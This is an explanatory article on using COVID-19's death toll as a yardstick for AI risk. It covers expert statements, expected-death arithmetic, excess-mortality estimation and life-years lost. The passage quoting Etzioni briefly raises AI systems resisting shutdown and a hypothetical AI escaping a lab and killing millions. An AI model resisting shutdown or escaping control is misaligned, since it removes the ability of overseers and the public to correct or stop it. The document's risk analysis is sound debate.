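# Using the death toll of COVID-19 as a yardstick for the risks of artificial intelligence

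## What the comparison is meant to answer

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often use the COVID-19 pandemic as a measure because it is recent, most people alive today lived through it, and statisticians can estimate its death toll. The disease caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, according to an estimate in 聯合新聞網's *蓋茲警告AI恐被製成生物武器*, a Taiwanese news report.

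The death toll of COVID-19 counts deaths that have already happened. AI has done some harm too, but people who compare it to COVID-19 nearly always mean harm that has not happened and may never happen, so nobody can count those deaths. The claim that "AI is worse than COVID" therefore has no settled meaning until the speaker picks a quantity: how many people would die if the harm occurred, how likely it is to occur, how many have died so far, or how much good the next dollar spent on the problem would do.

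### Four uses of one pandemic

The best-known comparison is about severity. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as ...". The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The statement classes AI with other very severe risks, but it gives no probability and doesn't mention COVID-19.

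Some of the press put COVID-19 in. *AI poses risk of extinction, tech leaders warn in open letter*, a news report on the statement, has AI posing as high a risk of killing off humankind as nuclear war and "COVID-like pandemics". That rewording makes two changes. A shared place on a list of priorities has become an equal risk, and "pandemics", a word that also covers an engineered plague, has shrunk to the one pandemic readers remember. Fifteen million deaths is about one person in 500, which is a long way from humankind. (The Center's own headline, which put extinction risk from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", cannot have helped.)

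Economists look back at 2020 for a different reason, to see what countries gave up to limit deaths. Charles I. Jones treats that sacrifice as a precedent for spending on AI risk in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a working paper that *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites. The sacrifice is a less reliable yardstick than the death toll, because governments may have given up too much or too little, and they were trying to stop a disease that was already killing people. The case for spending can also be made without the pandemic. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses the slang term for the probability that AI destroys humanity, makes it with a model of economic growth. In that model, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate the risk, even if its probability were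 only around 1%.

Other writers use COVID-19 to show how quickly AI could change people's lives. One essay on AI takes its readers back to February 2020, when the virus was already spreading but most people in Europe and America had not yet changed their plans. Those plans then changed within weeks. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic*, from March 2020, describes two conversations with Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. At the time of the first, in early March, COVID-19 was only starting to spread in earnest in Europe and the United States; by the second, the pandemic had clearly arrived. An analogy of timing relies on this speed and not on the death toll. Someone could fully accept it and still expect AI to disrupt a great many jobs but kill no one.

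Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and a large funder of global health, means the comparison much more literally. He fears a pandemic that someone created with the help of AI. At a *Financial Times* summit in London on 4 November 2026, he warned that a biological incident involving AI could do far more damage than COVID-19, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *盖茨批评特朗普政府* (2026). He thinks the most pressing danger is malicious people using AI tools to build biological weapons or attack weak points in computer security. He worries most about "open" models, which developers can use for free and strip of their safeguards. He wants remedies that include mass monitoring of air, sewage and blood to catch such an outbreak early.

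Gates's remarks are hard to turn into a number. In January, the headline of *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon* (Pringle, 2026) described the weapon as "akin to the COVID pandemic". By September he was talking about "a billion deaths", a phrase used in the headline of *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A billion is some 67 times the 15 million deaths of 2020 and 2021, so "worse than COVID" could mean anything from a slightly larger pandemic to the worst event in human history. None of these accounts reports him giving a probability. *ביל גייטס*, from the Israeli site ynet, cautions that AI systems cannot at present create a pandemic on their own, and that a biological weapon still requires a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. The fear is that AI removes some of those obstacles and that more people therefore try.

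The severity comparison and the pandemic scenario also overlap. Bova reports in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* that Hendrycks, explaining the 2023 statement to reporters, listed bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics among the ways AI could do large-scale harm. A pandemic of that sort is also an AI catastrophe, so anyone comparing "AI" with "pandemics" has to decide which category to count it in, and that decision can change which category has the larger total.

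### "The worry is the virus"

Oren Etzioni, a professor at the University of Washington and the first chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, by contrast, worries more about a virus than about AI. In September 2026, the *New York Times* reporters Broad and Metz asked him, for *AI could possibly end humanity*, to choose between an AI that escapes a laboratory and kills millions and a virus that does the same. He said "it is no contest. The worry is the virus." Of AI systems that would resist being shut down, he said "We are very far away".

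Etzioni gives both events the same toll, millions of dead, so he disagrees with the pessimists only about probability. The historical record gives him some support, since diseases have killed millions many times, most recently with COVID-19, and no AI has escaped and killed millions. But the record cannot settle how likely a new kind of event is, and Etzioni gives his judgement of that likelihood without putting a figure on it.

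Two of the other people Broad and Metz interviewed question the basis for the high estimates. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company and was at Oxford when these ideas took shape there, complains that too many thinkers fit every event into a story they have told for more than a decade. Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, similarly describes a "frame" that was in place before the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. A long-held belief may still be true, but if a forecaster held the same fear before any of the present evidence existed, it is reasonable to ask how much the forecast is based on that evidence rather than on habit.

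James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told the same reporters, "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones." His example is that people think flying is more dangerous than driving, when the opposite is true. Etzioni's side can cite this, since AI is new, poorly understood and outside most people's control. But a public that has lived through COVID-19 may also have grown used to pandemics and now worry too little about the next one, and its level of worry is an equally poor guide to both risks.

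Etzioni compares an AI that escapes with a virus that escapes. Gates describes a virus that someone makes with AI's help and releases on purpose, which is neither of Etzioni's two cases. Their views therefore don't conflict on every point, and a person could agree with Etzioni that runaway AI is a distant worry and also agree with Gates.

In March 2020, before most of this argument began, Ord was already using COVID-19 to explain larger risks. He told Axios that the disease did not plausibly threaten humanity's existence and did not compare with the plague or the influenza of 1918, but he wanted people to learn from the fumbled response. Humanity, he said, "mostly learns through trial and error", which works only while the last error is fresh in memory. That makes it a poor way to prepare for once-in-a-century events, and it cannot work at all for an event that leaves nobody to learn from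 it. Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe this century, from all causes, at one in six, and thought engineered pandemics and out-of-control AI were the most likely causes. His argument uses COVID-19 as an example of governments responding poorly, so the size of its death toll hardly matters.

### The terms, with a small example

Most of the disagreement above comes from people answering different questions. A made-up country of 100 million people illustrates how widely the answers can differ. Over the next ten years, it faces three dangers: an influenza epidemic, an accident with a new technology, and contaminated wells that already kill 1,000 people a year.

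| Danger | Chance in ten years | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | One resident's chance of dying of it | Expected deaths that the next $1 million prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza epidemic | 50% | 100,000 | 50,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| Technological accident | 0.1% | 20 million | 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 20 |
| Contaminated wells | Certain | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 400 |

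The second column of the table gives each event's probability, and the third gives its severity, the number of deaths it would cause. Multiplying the two and summing over the possible events gives the expected deaths. The technical term "expected" is slightly misleading, because 20,000 deaths is not a possible outcome of the accident. Over the next ten years it will kill either 20 million people or nobody, and 20,000 is the average of those outcomes, weighted by probability.

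The accident is the worst danger, by a factor of 200 over the epidemic, but the epidemic is more likely to kill a given resident. The next million dollars should go to the wells, which come last on both of those counts, because filters are cheap and they work. The final column does not follow from the others because it depends on what people can do about a danger and how much they are already doing. If those figures were different, for example because nobody knew how to make the accident less likely, the money would move while the rest of the table stayed the same.

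The wells are the only harm in the table that has already happened; the other two rows are forecasts. Some people would start with the wells for that reason alone. When the 2023 statement came out, TechTarget reported the objection that society should deal with the existing problem of AI bias instead of possible extinction. This is reasonable, because an official can count the people the wells have killed and check next year whether the filters helped. But a rare and enormous event doesn't appear in the record until it occurs, so a government that acts only on harm that has already happened will always act too late to prevent it.

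To compare deaths with dollars, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the total that people would pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death among them. US policy uses about that figure. It is not an estimate of what a particular person is worth. *Containment efficiency and control strategies for the Corona pandemic costs* (2020) uses a different, deliberately cautious method. It values a premature death in the pandemic at about 11 times the value of one year of life, and notes that the value of a statistical life is often much higher.

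*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* applies both ideas to AI. The paper supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and that it also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the paper converts into 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion. These figures imply an average epidemic of about 1.4 million deaths and a value of a little over $8 million per death. Even at the higher probability, 99 years in 100 would pass with no such epidemic. The whole estimate depends on the assumption about what AI can teach a graduate to do.

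For AI in particular, it also matters whether a catastrophe would be existential, meaning that it would cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A catastrophe can be immense without being existential. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Bill Gates* reports that Gates made this distinction in his September interview with NBC, saying that AI is powerful enough to bring about events that kill a billion people, but that wiping out all of humanity would be very hard.

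Suppose that the accident in the table would kill all 100 million residents, still with a chance of one in 1,000. Its expected deaths rise to 100,000, and any one resident becomes more likely to die from it than from the epidemic. This figure leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Whether to count them, and how much, is an ethical question that cannot be settled with mortality statistics. Even a very small probability can also mean many expected deaths when a whole population is at risk. Broad and Metz cite Ord's estimate of a one in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic within a century, which they present as low. If such a pandemic killed everyone now alive, that chance would mean more than 250 million expected deaths.

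The death toll of COVID-19 would fill only one entry in a table like this one, the severity of a single pandemic, and that figure depends on how one counts the deaths. The toll covers past deaths, so a reader who wants to know their own risk needs the odds of the next pandemic and the harm the virus still does each year. The toll also doesn't measure what another million dollars would buy.

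## Counting the pandemic's deaths

Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO) for 2020 to 2023, counting only deaths they officially recorded as caused by the disease. The estimate of excess deaths for the same period is about 22.1 million. Excess deaths are deaths from all causes beyond the number that past trends suggest would have occurred without the pandemic. Both figures appear in WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026), and either can be called "the death toll of COVID-19". The choice between them can therefore change a comparison with AI by a factor of three.

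### Why the official count is too low

A death enters the official count only if somebody connects it with the virus. That usually takes a positive test, and early in the pandemic most places had too few tests. In *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (*Lancet*, 2022), the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle writes that many old people in rich countries, particularly in care homes, probably died of COVID-19 in those months without anyone recording it as the cause. IHME also points to weak systems for registering deaths, disagreement among doctors about when to attribute an infected person's death to COVID-19, and political considerations that seem to have prevented accurate reporting in some places.

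Countries also follow different rules for counting deaths. Some report only hospital deaths, so they may miss people who die at home, according to Our World in Data's *Excess mortality during the Coronavirus pandemic (COVID-19)*. Some require a positive test, while others accept a doctor's judgement that the patient probably had the disease. Even the United States, which has good records and plenty of laboratories, confirmed 350,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2020 but had roughly 480,000 excess deaths.

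In much of the world the problem is more basic, because nobody records what people die of. A country that doesn't know what its people normally die of can hardly say how many died of a new disease. About 61 million people died in 2023. Countries reported a cause for only about a third of those deaths, and a usefully specific cause for only about a fifth, according to WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026). Nearly one country in three has never sent WHO any data on causes of death.

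### Subtracting the deaths that would have happened anyway

Estimates of excess deaths avoid the problem of diagnosis because they start with deaths from all causes. The difficulty is in estimating how many people would have died in 2020 without the pandemic, a number that must be subtracted from the total but that nobody can observe.

Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, describe how WHO's team estimated that number. For most countries they took the deaths of 2015 to 2019 and fitted a curve with two components. One is the trend from year to year, which usually rises as a population grows and ages. The other is the season, since more people die in some months than in others. They then extended the curve through 2020 and 2021, month by month, and subtracted:

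excess deaths = deaths that occurred − deaths expected

Suppose that 100,000 people died in a small country in 2015, and that annual deaths rose by 2,000 every year, to 108,000 in 2019. If that trend continued, the expected number of deaths would be 110,000 in 2020 and 112,000 in 2021, a total of 222,000. Suppose the country recorded 121,000 deaths in 2020 and 124,000 in 2021, a total of 245,000. It then had 23,000 excess deaths, which means that deaths were 10.4% higher than expected. Statisticians call that percentage the P-score and use it to compare countries of different sizes and ages. If doctors attributed 15,000 deaths to COVID-19, there were about 1.5 excess deaths for every reported COVID-19 death.

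The season matters when the statistician estimates excess deaths for a single month. If July normally accounts for 7% of the country's deaths, the expected number for July 2021 is 7,840, and if 10,000 people died that month, the excess is 2,160. A statistician who divided the year's expected deaths by twelve would find an excess of only 667 and might miss a summer wave.

Real deaths never fall exactly on a line, because some winters bring worse influenza than others. If the scatter of past years suggests that the two-year total without a pandemic would very probably have been between 218,000 and 226,000, then the excess is between 19,000 and 27,000. All of that uncertainty comes from estimating the expected deaths, because the registry in this example counted every actual death.

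The range does not include the possibility that the statistician drew the wrong kind of line. Here are three ways of setting the expected number, or baseline, for the same country:

| Baseline | Expected deaths, 2020–2021 | Excess deaths | Excess deaths per reported death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the trend of 2015–2019 | 222,000 | 23,000 | 1.5 |
| Repeat the 2019 figure | 216,000 | 29,000 | 1.9 |
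| Repeat the average of 2015–2019 | 208,000 | 37,000 | 2.5 |

The five-year average gives an excess 60% higher than the trend does, and the additional 14,000 excess deaths only reflect a growing, ageing population. Our World in Data used such an average until September 2021, then switched to a projection that allows for the trend. The choice of baseline also matters more in the later years of a pandemic. In this country, the two baselines differ by 6,000 deaths in 2020 and by 12,000 in 2023.

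WHO's team overestimated excess deaths in Germany, even though the country has excellent records. WHO had scaled up German deaths for 2016 to 2018 on the assumption that the registry had missed some, which created an artificial dip in 2019. The team's spline curve followed the dip, so its projection of expected deaths was too low, and the estimate came to 195,000 excess deaths, with an interval from 161,000 to 229,000. When Msemburi and colleagues used the unadjusted records and a straight line instead, they got 122,000, with an interval from 101,000 to 143,000. The two intervals do not overlap, although both calculations used the same German deaths for 2020 and 2021. A 95% interval measures how uncertain an estimate is on the assumption that the model is right.

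### Countries without usable records

A global estimate of excess deaths also requires estimates for countries that cannot supply a count of deaths from all causes. When Msemburi and colleagues did their work, 100 of WHO's 194 member states had monthly national counts for at least part of the pandemic. These included 51 of 53 countries in the European region, but only 6 of 47 in the African region and 2 of 11 in the South-East Asia region.

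Some of the other countries had partial data. China, Vietnam and Sri Lanka had published annual totals, which the team divided among the months. For India, Indonesia, Turkey and Argentina, the team scaled up figures from some regions. If a region normally has 10% of a country's deaths, the national total is about ten times what that region recorded.

For countries with no figures at all, the team predicted the deaths from other facts about the country. They started with the expected deaths for each month and multiplied them by a relative rate, here called θ:

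predicted deaths = expected deaths × θ

A θ of 1 means a normal month. If 10,000 people would normally die in a month and θ is 1.15, the model predicts 11,500 deaths, of which 1,500 are excess. The team estimated θ with a regression on the countries that did have records:

log θ = constant + effects of fixed traits + effects of monthly conditions + random variation

The fixed traits are whether the country has a high income, how many of its people died of cardiovascular disease in 2019, and how common diabetes was. The monthly conditions are the reported COVID-19 death rate, the share of tests that came back positive, the temperature, and the strictness of lockdowns and other containment measures. The team let the effects of the monthly conditions change gradually, since the same rate of positive tests might not mean the same thing in 2021 as in 2020.

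To check the model, they removed each country's data in turn, predicted its deaths from the remaining countries, and compared the prediction with the real figure. This is a good test of how well the model predicts deaths in countries that keep records, but a weaker one for countries that don't, because those countries also tend to be poorer and younger and to have weaker hospitals. WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) acknowledges this as one of the more important limitations. Two of the predictors, reported deaths and positive tests, are also least reliable in those countries.

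The estimate for a single country with no records may be badly wrong, but the global total is more reliable because observed deaths make up most of it. Countries too poor to register deaths are also unlikely to have diagnosed COVID-19 accurately. Where African countries had usable records, Msemburi and colleagues found about one excess death per reported death in Tunisia, 2.62 in South Africa, 12 in Egypt and more than 20 in Algeria, so their average of about 8 for the whole region is not unreasonable.

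The records have not improved much since. According to WHO, over 90% of high-income countries supplied data on deaths from all causes throughout the pandemic, but fewer than half of lower-middle-income countries and no low-income countries did. Fewer countries had supplied figures for 2023 than for 2020.

### The global estimates

WHO, IHME and *The Economist* have made the best-known global estimates. IHME's 2022 study put excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 at 18.2 million. IHME's more recent *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, part of its regular survey of causes of death, estimates deaths from COVID-19 itself, including undiagnosed ones. *The Economist* trained a machine-learning model to make its estimate, which a Nature news article reported as a range before WHO had published its own global figure.

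| Source | Period | What it measures | Method | Deaths (millions) | 95% interval (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries' reports to WHO | 2020–2023 | Reported deaths | Official counts | 7.0 | None |
| WHO | 2020–2023 | Excess deaths | Death records, with a statistical model for the gaps | 22.1 | 20.6–23.6 |
| WHO | 2021 only | Excess deaths | Same | 10.4 | 9.6–11.1 |
| WHO | 2023 only | Excess deaths | Same | 3.3 | 2.5–4.1 |
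| Msemburi and colleagues, for WHO | 2020–2021 | Excess deaths | Earlier version of WHO's model | 14.83 | 13.23–16.58 |
| IHME's 2022 *Lancet* study | 2020–2021 | Excess deaths | Regression on the rate of excess deaths | 18.2 | 17.1–19.6 |
| IHME's *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* | 2020–2023 | Deaths from COVID-19 itself | Estimates for each cause of death | 18.0 | 17.2–18.7 |
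| *The Economist*, in Nature | Start of the pandemic to the time of the article | Excess deaths | Machine learning | Range only | 12–22 |

WHO's two totals, 14.83 and 22.1 million, look like a large revision, but nearly all of the difference is due to the period. For 2021, the worst year, the estimate barely moved, from 10.36 to 10.4 million. For 2020 WHO now thinks that deaths were 6.2% above normal, where it previously thought 8%, and this takes the year from about 4.5 million excess deaths to somewhere around 3.5 million. The first two years therefore come to roughly 14 million under the new method, a little less than before, and the other 8 million died in 2022 and 2023. (The yearly split is rough arithmetic from the percentages.)

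WHO's earlier estimate and IHME's 18.2 million cover the same two years and measure the same thing, yet they differ by more than 3 million deaths, and their intervals don't overlap. The difference comes entirely from method and data. Msemburi and colleagues call IHME's approach "unprincipled and not transparent". They say it calculates uncertainty the same way for all countries, regardless of population, which makes the intervals wrong. As competitors they are hardly neutral, and their own model had just gone wrong on Germany. But their complaint about population is specific, and it gives a reason to be cautious about IHME's narrow interval.

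They also doubt the intervals from *The Economist*. Its model combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The magazine measures uncertainty by refitting the model to reshuffled versions of the data, but according to Msemburi and colleagues, no theory supports using that technique with this kind of model. The magazine's range does contain both of the other estimates. In its notes to the tracker, *Covid-19 data*, *The Economist* says the interval widens where a country has less data, as it should. Our World in Data summarises the model's result as two to four times the number of confirmed deaths.

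IHME's two figures are easy to confuse. It estimates 18.2 million excess deaths over two years and 18.0 million deaths from the disease itself over four years. The 4.1 million gap between WHO's 22.1 million and IHME's 18.0 million can't be read as the number of people who died of the pandemic's side effects, because the two institutions disagree about much else. They even differ on reported deaths for 2020 and 2021, which WHO put at 5.42 million and IHME at 5.94 million.

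### India

India's death toll matters most to the global total and is also the most disputed. India had reported about 534,000 COVID-19 deaths to WHO by December 2025, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Trend (2026). Msemburi and colleagues estimate 4.74 million excess deaths in India for 2020 and 2021 alone, about nine times the official count and nearly a third of the world's total. India's government rejected the estimate and objected to the use of a model.

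For the scaling-up model, the team had death counts from 17 of India's 36 states and union territories, though not for every month in every state. Some counts came from state governments' registration websites and others from journalists, including the data team of the newspaper *The Hindu*. The team assumed that these states kept their usual share of India's deaths during the pandemic.

That assumption can fail badly. Suppose a country expects a million deaths, 100,000 of them in the only state with records. If that state then records 130,000, the method gives a national estimate of 1.3 million deaths, an excess of 300,000. But if deaths rose by only 10% in the other states, the true excess is 120,000, and the estimate is two and a half times the true figure. If deaths in the other states rose by more than 30%, the estimate would be too low. Having records from 17 states is much safer than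 having them from one, but if the virus hit those states unusually hard or unusually lightly, the national estimate would still be wrong.

The interval for India, from 3.31 to 6.45 million deaths, reflects some of this. It is 3.1 million deaths wide, and the interval for the entire world is 3.4 million wide, so most of the uncertainty in WHO's earlier global estimate was about India.

IHME's *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* estimates that COVID-19 itself killed 3.08 million Indians between 2020 and 2023, with an interval from 2.92 to 3.28 million. That is lower than WHO's figure, as expected for a figure that excludes indirect deaths, but still almost six times the number India reported.

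In a few places in India, researchers can count deaths directly instead of modelling missing records. *All-Cause Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic in a Rural Area* covers one such place in the north, where 2,637 people died between 2015 and 2023. Deaths there were slightly below the expected number in 2020, 23.9% above it in 2021, and below it again in the next two years. In May 2021 they were 167% above the number that a regression predicted, or 224% above the five-year average. The excess for all of 2021 was only 72 deaths, too few to extrapolate to a country of well over a billion people. The timing does match the catastrophic wave that Msemburi and colleagues find in India in the middle of 2021. The quick return to normal is a reason to be careful about 2022 and 2023, when India may have had few excess deaths or many.

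India's official count is very unlikely to be close to the country's full death toll. It is much less clear whether the true number is nearer to 3 million or 6 million, and that uncertainty carries over to any global total that includes India.

### What the excess contains

Excess deaths include people who died of the infection and people who died because a hospital was full or because they were afraid to go to one. Deaths that would have occurred in a normal year but didn't, for instance because lockdowns kept people off the roads or away from influenza, reduce the total. In the small country above, the 23,000 excess deaths might consist of 21,000 deaths from infection plus 4,000 from disrupted care, minus 2,000 that the restrictions prevented. They might also consist of 15,000 from infection and 8,000 from disrupted care, with none prevented. Because both combinations give the same total,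 a more careful baseline can't show which is correct.

Msemburi and colleagues argue that infection caused most of the excess deaths in many countries. Australia, Japan and New Zealand kept the virus largely under control in 2020 and 2021, and Malaysia, Mongolia and Uruguay did so in 2020. All six had restrictions and disruption but little excess mortality. If disruption alone killed people in large numbers, more people should have died in these countries. The argument is weaker for places where COVID-19 overwhelmed the hospitals, because there the disruption and the virus came together. In a working paper on England cited by Our World in Data, Fetzer and Rauh find at least one avoidable death in hospital from another cause for every 30 deaths from COVID-19. This is a small addition, but England's health service is better equipped than most.

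The deaths that the restrictions prevented can make excess deaths lower than reported deaths, as Msemburi and colleagues found for France. Mortality displacement, where the disease kills people who would have died soon afterwards, can have the same effect. War raises excess deaths. Armenia fought a war in 2020, and only some of its excess deaths that year were related to the pandemic. WHO says that it removes deaths from conflicts and disasters from its final estimates, but in a country with poor records it can only do so approximately.

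According to WHO, for every reported COVID-19 death there was nearly one additional excess death in 2020 and about nine in 2023. Excess deaths fell by two thirds between 2021 and 2023, but reported deaths fell faster, to something like 330,000 in 2023 if the ratio is right. WHO attributes the ratio's rise in 2021 largely to indirect deaths from overstretched health care. Many countries stopped testing widely from 2022, and WHO thinks unreported COVID-19 deaths increasingly explain the gap since then.

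A lack of testing seems to explain only part of the gap. IHME estimates that COVID-19 itself killed 797,000 people in 2023, a total that is supposed to include undiagnosed deaths. If so, the lack of testing accounts for fewer than 500,000 of the roughly 3 million excess deaths that countries did not report as COVID-19. The other 2.5 million would have to come from lasting damage to health and health care, from an IHME estimate that is too low, or from a baseline that is too low. The baseline may be unreliable because the last normal year was four years earlier. About 61 million people died in 2023, so a 1% error in the expected deaths would change the excess by nearly 600,000. The figure for 2023 is the least certain part of the 22.1 million. The figure for 2021, when deaths were almost 18% above normal, is much harder to attribute to errors in the estimates.

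### Which figure to use

The best COVID-19 figure for a comparison is the one counted in the same way as the AI deaths. A forecast of all the deaths that would follow from an AI catastrophe, including those caused by failing hospitals or food supplies, matches the 22.1 million excess deaths of 2020 to 2023. A forecast of how many people an engineered virus would kill by infecting them is closer to IHME's 18.0 million. A list of deaths that news reports or courts have blamed on AI is best compared with the 7.0 million reported deaths, because both include only deaths that somebody linked to the cause. For a disaster that lasts a year, the 2021 toll is a better match than the toll of the whole pandemic. If a conclusion holds at 23.6 million deaths but fails at 20.6 million, the evidence on COVID-19 is not precise enough to support it.

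Counting excess deaths instead of reported deaths also triples the break-even probability, the probability at which a possible future event has as many expected deaths as COVID-19 caused.

Many people will continue to see the figure of 15 million, which also appeared in the Taiwanese news report on Bill Gates's warnings. It comes from WHO's May 2022 announcement, which PAHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) reproduces. The number had a long time to spread, because WHO still described its estimates for 2020 and 2021 as the latest in February 2025. It remains a reasonable estimate for those two years, but it is about 7 million too low for the pandemic up to 2023, a shortfall as large as the total deaths countries officially reported for all four years. Gates's billion deaths would be 45 times the newer figure of 22.1 million and 143 times the reported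 deaths.

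## From deaths to harm

A death toll counts a death at 90 the same as a death at 20, and it leaves out everyone who survived. Both limitations affect a comparison with AI. COVID-19 killed mostly old people, whereas many of the AI catastrophes people fear would kill people of every age.

### Life-years lost

WHO estimates that about 65% of the 22.1 million excess deaths between 2020 and 2023 were among people aged 65 or over. Another 23% were among people aged 45 to 64, 10% among those aged 25 to 44, and 3% among those under 25. In 2021, the worst year, there were 3,305 excess deaths per 100,000 men aged 85 and over, or about one man in 30. That was more than ten times the rate for people in their late fifties.

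To take account of age, statisticians count life-years lost, the years that the dead could otherwise have expected to live:

life-years lost = sum over all ages of (deaths at that age × remaining life expectancy at that age)

The remaining life expectancy comes from a life table, which lists how many more years people of each age live on average. Suppose 1,000 people die at 80, with nine years left according to the table, and 100 people die at 40, with 42 years left. Together they lose 9,000 + 4,200 = 13,200 life-years. The 40-year-olds account for 9% of the deaths but 32% of the life-years lost.

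WHO's *World Health Statistics 2023* (2023) estimates that 336.8 million life-years were lost in the 14.9 million excess deaths of 2020 and 2021, or 22.6 years per death. The last column of the table below is calculated from WHO's percentages.

| Age at death | Share of excess deaths | Share of life-years lost | Life-years lost per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 5% | 10% | About 45 |
| 45 to 64 | 31% | 47% | About 34 |
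| 65 and over | 64% | 43% | About 15 |

In WHO's newer estimate, which runs to 2023, people under 45 make up 13% of the excess deaths instead of 5%. If the years lost per death within each age group are unchanged, the average loss rises slightly, to about 23 years per death, and the total for the whole pandemic is a little over 500 million life-years.

An AI disaster that killed people regardless of age would take many more years of life per death than COVID-19 did. If its victims lost an average of 50 years each, it would match COVID-19's total loss of life-years with about 10 million deaths, less than half the pandemic's toll.

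The same loss can look enormous or small, depending on how a writer presents it. Geddes (2023), in *Global health progress has stagnated, putting countless lives at risk, WHO warns*, quotes WHO's description of the 336.8 million years of life lost as over five years every second. That total equals about 16 days for each person in the world. MLO's *COVID-19 eliminated a decade of progress in global level of life expectancy* reports that global life expectancy fell by 1.8 years between 2019 and 2021, to 71.4 years, which is about 40 times those 16 days.

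These figures don't conflict. Life expectancy in 2021 is how long a baby would live on average if the death rates of 2021, the worst year of the pandemic, applied throughout its life. Multiplying the 1.8-year drop by the world's population gives 14 billion life-years, which is more than 40 times the number actually lost.

### Why the life table may be too generous

WHO's average of 22.6 years is probably too high. It relies on a life table, which gives the average years left for everyone of a given age, but COVID-19 was more likely to kill people who were already ill. Suppose half of all 80-year-olds are healthy and have 12 years left, and the other half are ill and have six. The life table would show the average of nine years. If the virus is three times as likely to kill the ill, 750 of every 1,000 victims would be ill. The 1,000 victims would lose 7,500 years in total, but the life table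 would put the loss at 9,000, which is a fifth too high.

The choice of life table also matters. Researchers who compare diseases across countries commonly use one based on the longest-lived populations, so that a death at 70 counts the same in Chad as in Japan. This is a reasonable ethical choice, but such a table overestimates how long 70-year-olds in Chad would have lived on average.

These assumptions can greatly affect estimates of the years that vaccines saved. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that vaccines prevented 2.533 million deaths and saved 14.8 million life-years, according to Particle.news' *COVID-19 Vaccination Prevented 2.53 Million Deaths Between 2020 and 2024*. That is fewer than six years per death, compared with WHO's 22.6. Older adults accounted for 90% of the lives saved, which partly explains the difference. But WHO's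 figures imply about 15 years per death even for people over 65, so much of the remaining difference probably comes from assumptions about how long these people had left.

At six years of life lost per death, the pandemic's 22.1 million excess deaths would come to about 130 million life-years instead of 500 million. Six years must be too low for the pandemic as a whole, since a third of the victims were under 65. Still, the possible error in life-years is about as large as the gap between reported and excess deaths.

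### Would they soon have died anyway?

Some people go much further and say that COVID-19 mainly killed people who had only months to live. If so, unusually few people should have died in the years after the pandemic, an effect called mortality displacement.

Chen, Ye and colleagues, in *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024*, looked for it in 34 countries with good records, nearly all of them rich. Their study, which appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in January 2026, covers 352 million deaths from 2015 to 2024. Like WHO's team, they extended the trend and seasons of 2015 to 2019, but they did so week by week up to 2024, separately for each sex and age group, and allowed for changes in population. They then calculated how much of the pandemic's excess a later shortfall had cancelled:

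displacement ratio = shortfall in 2023 and 2024 ÷ excess in 2020 to 2022

In Poland, for example, there were 520 excess deaths per 100,000 people from 2020 to 2022. Deaths were then 39 per 100,000 below the expected number in 2023 and 71 below it in 2024. The shortfall of 110 is 21% of the excess. (Chen and colleagues also tried a version that counts 2023 as part of the pandemic.)

| Country | Excess deaths per 100,000, 2020–2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Displacement ratio |
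|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | −21 | 8 | −22 | Not calculated |
| Sweden | 131 | 35 | 4 | Not calculated |
| Greece | 355 | −1 | −34 | 10% |
| United States | 405 | 25 | 3 | Not calculated |
| Poland | 520 | −39 | −71 | 21% |
| Latvia | 540 | −5 | −109 | 21% |
| Lithuania | 814 | 97 | 115 | Not calculated |
| Bulgaria | 1,070 | 9 | 37 | Not calculated |

Only Greece, Latvia and Poland had statistically significant displacement. Bulgaria's excess deaths exceeded 1% of its population, the highest share among the 34 countries, and no shortfall followed. In Lithuania, deaths in 2024 were still well above the pre-pandemic trend. Bloomberg's *Covid Left Lasting Rise in Deaths in Rich Countries, Study Shows* (2026) presents these findings as a challenge to the claim that most victims would soon have died anyway.

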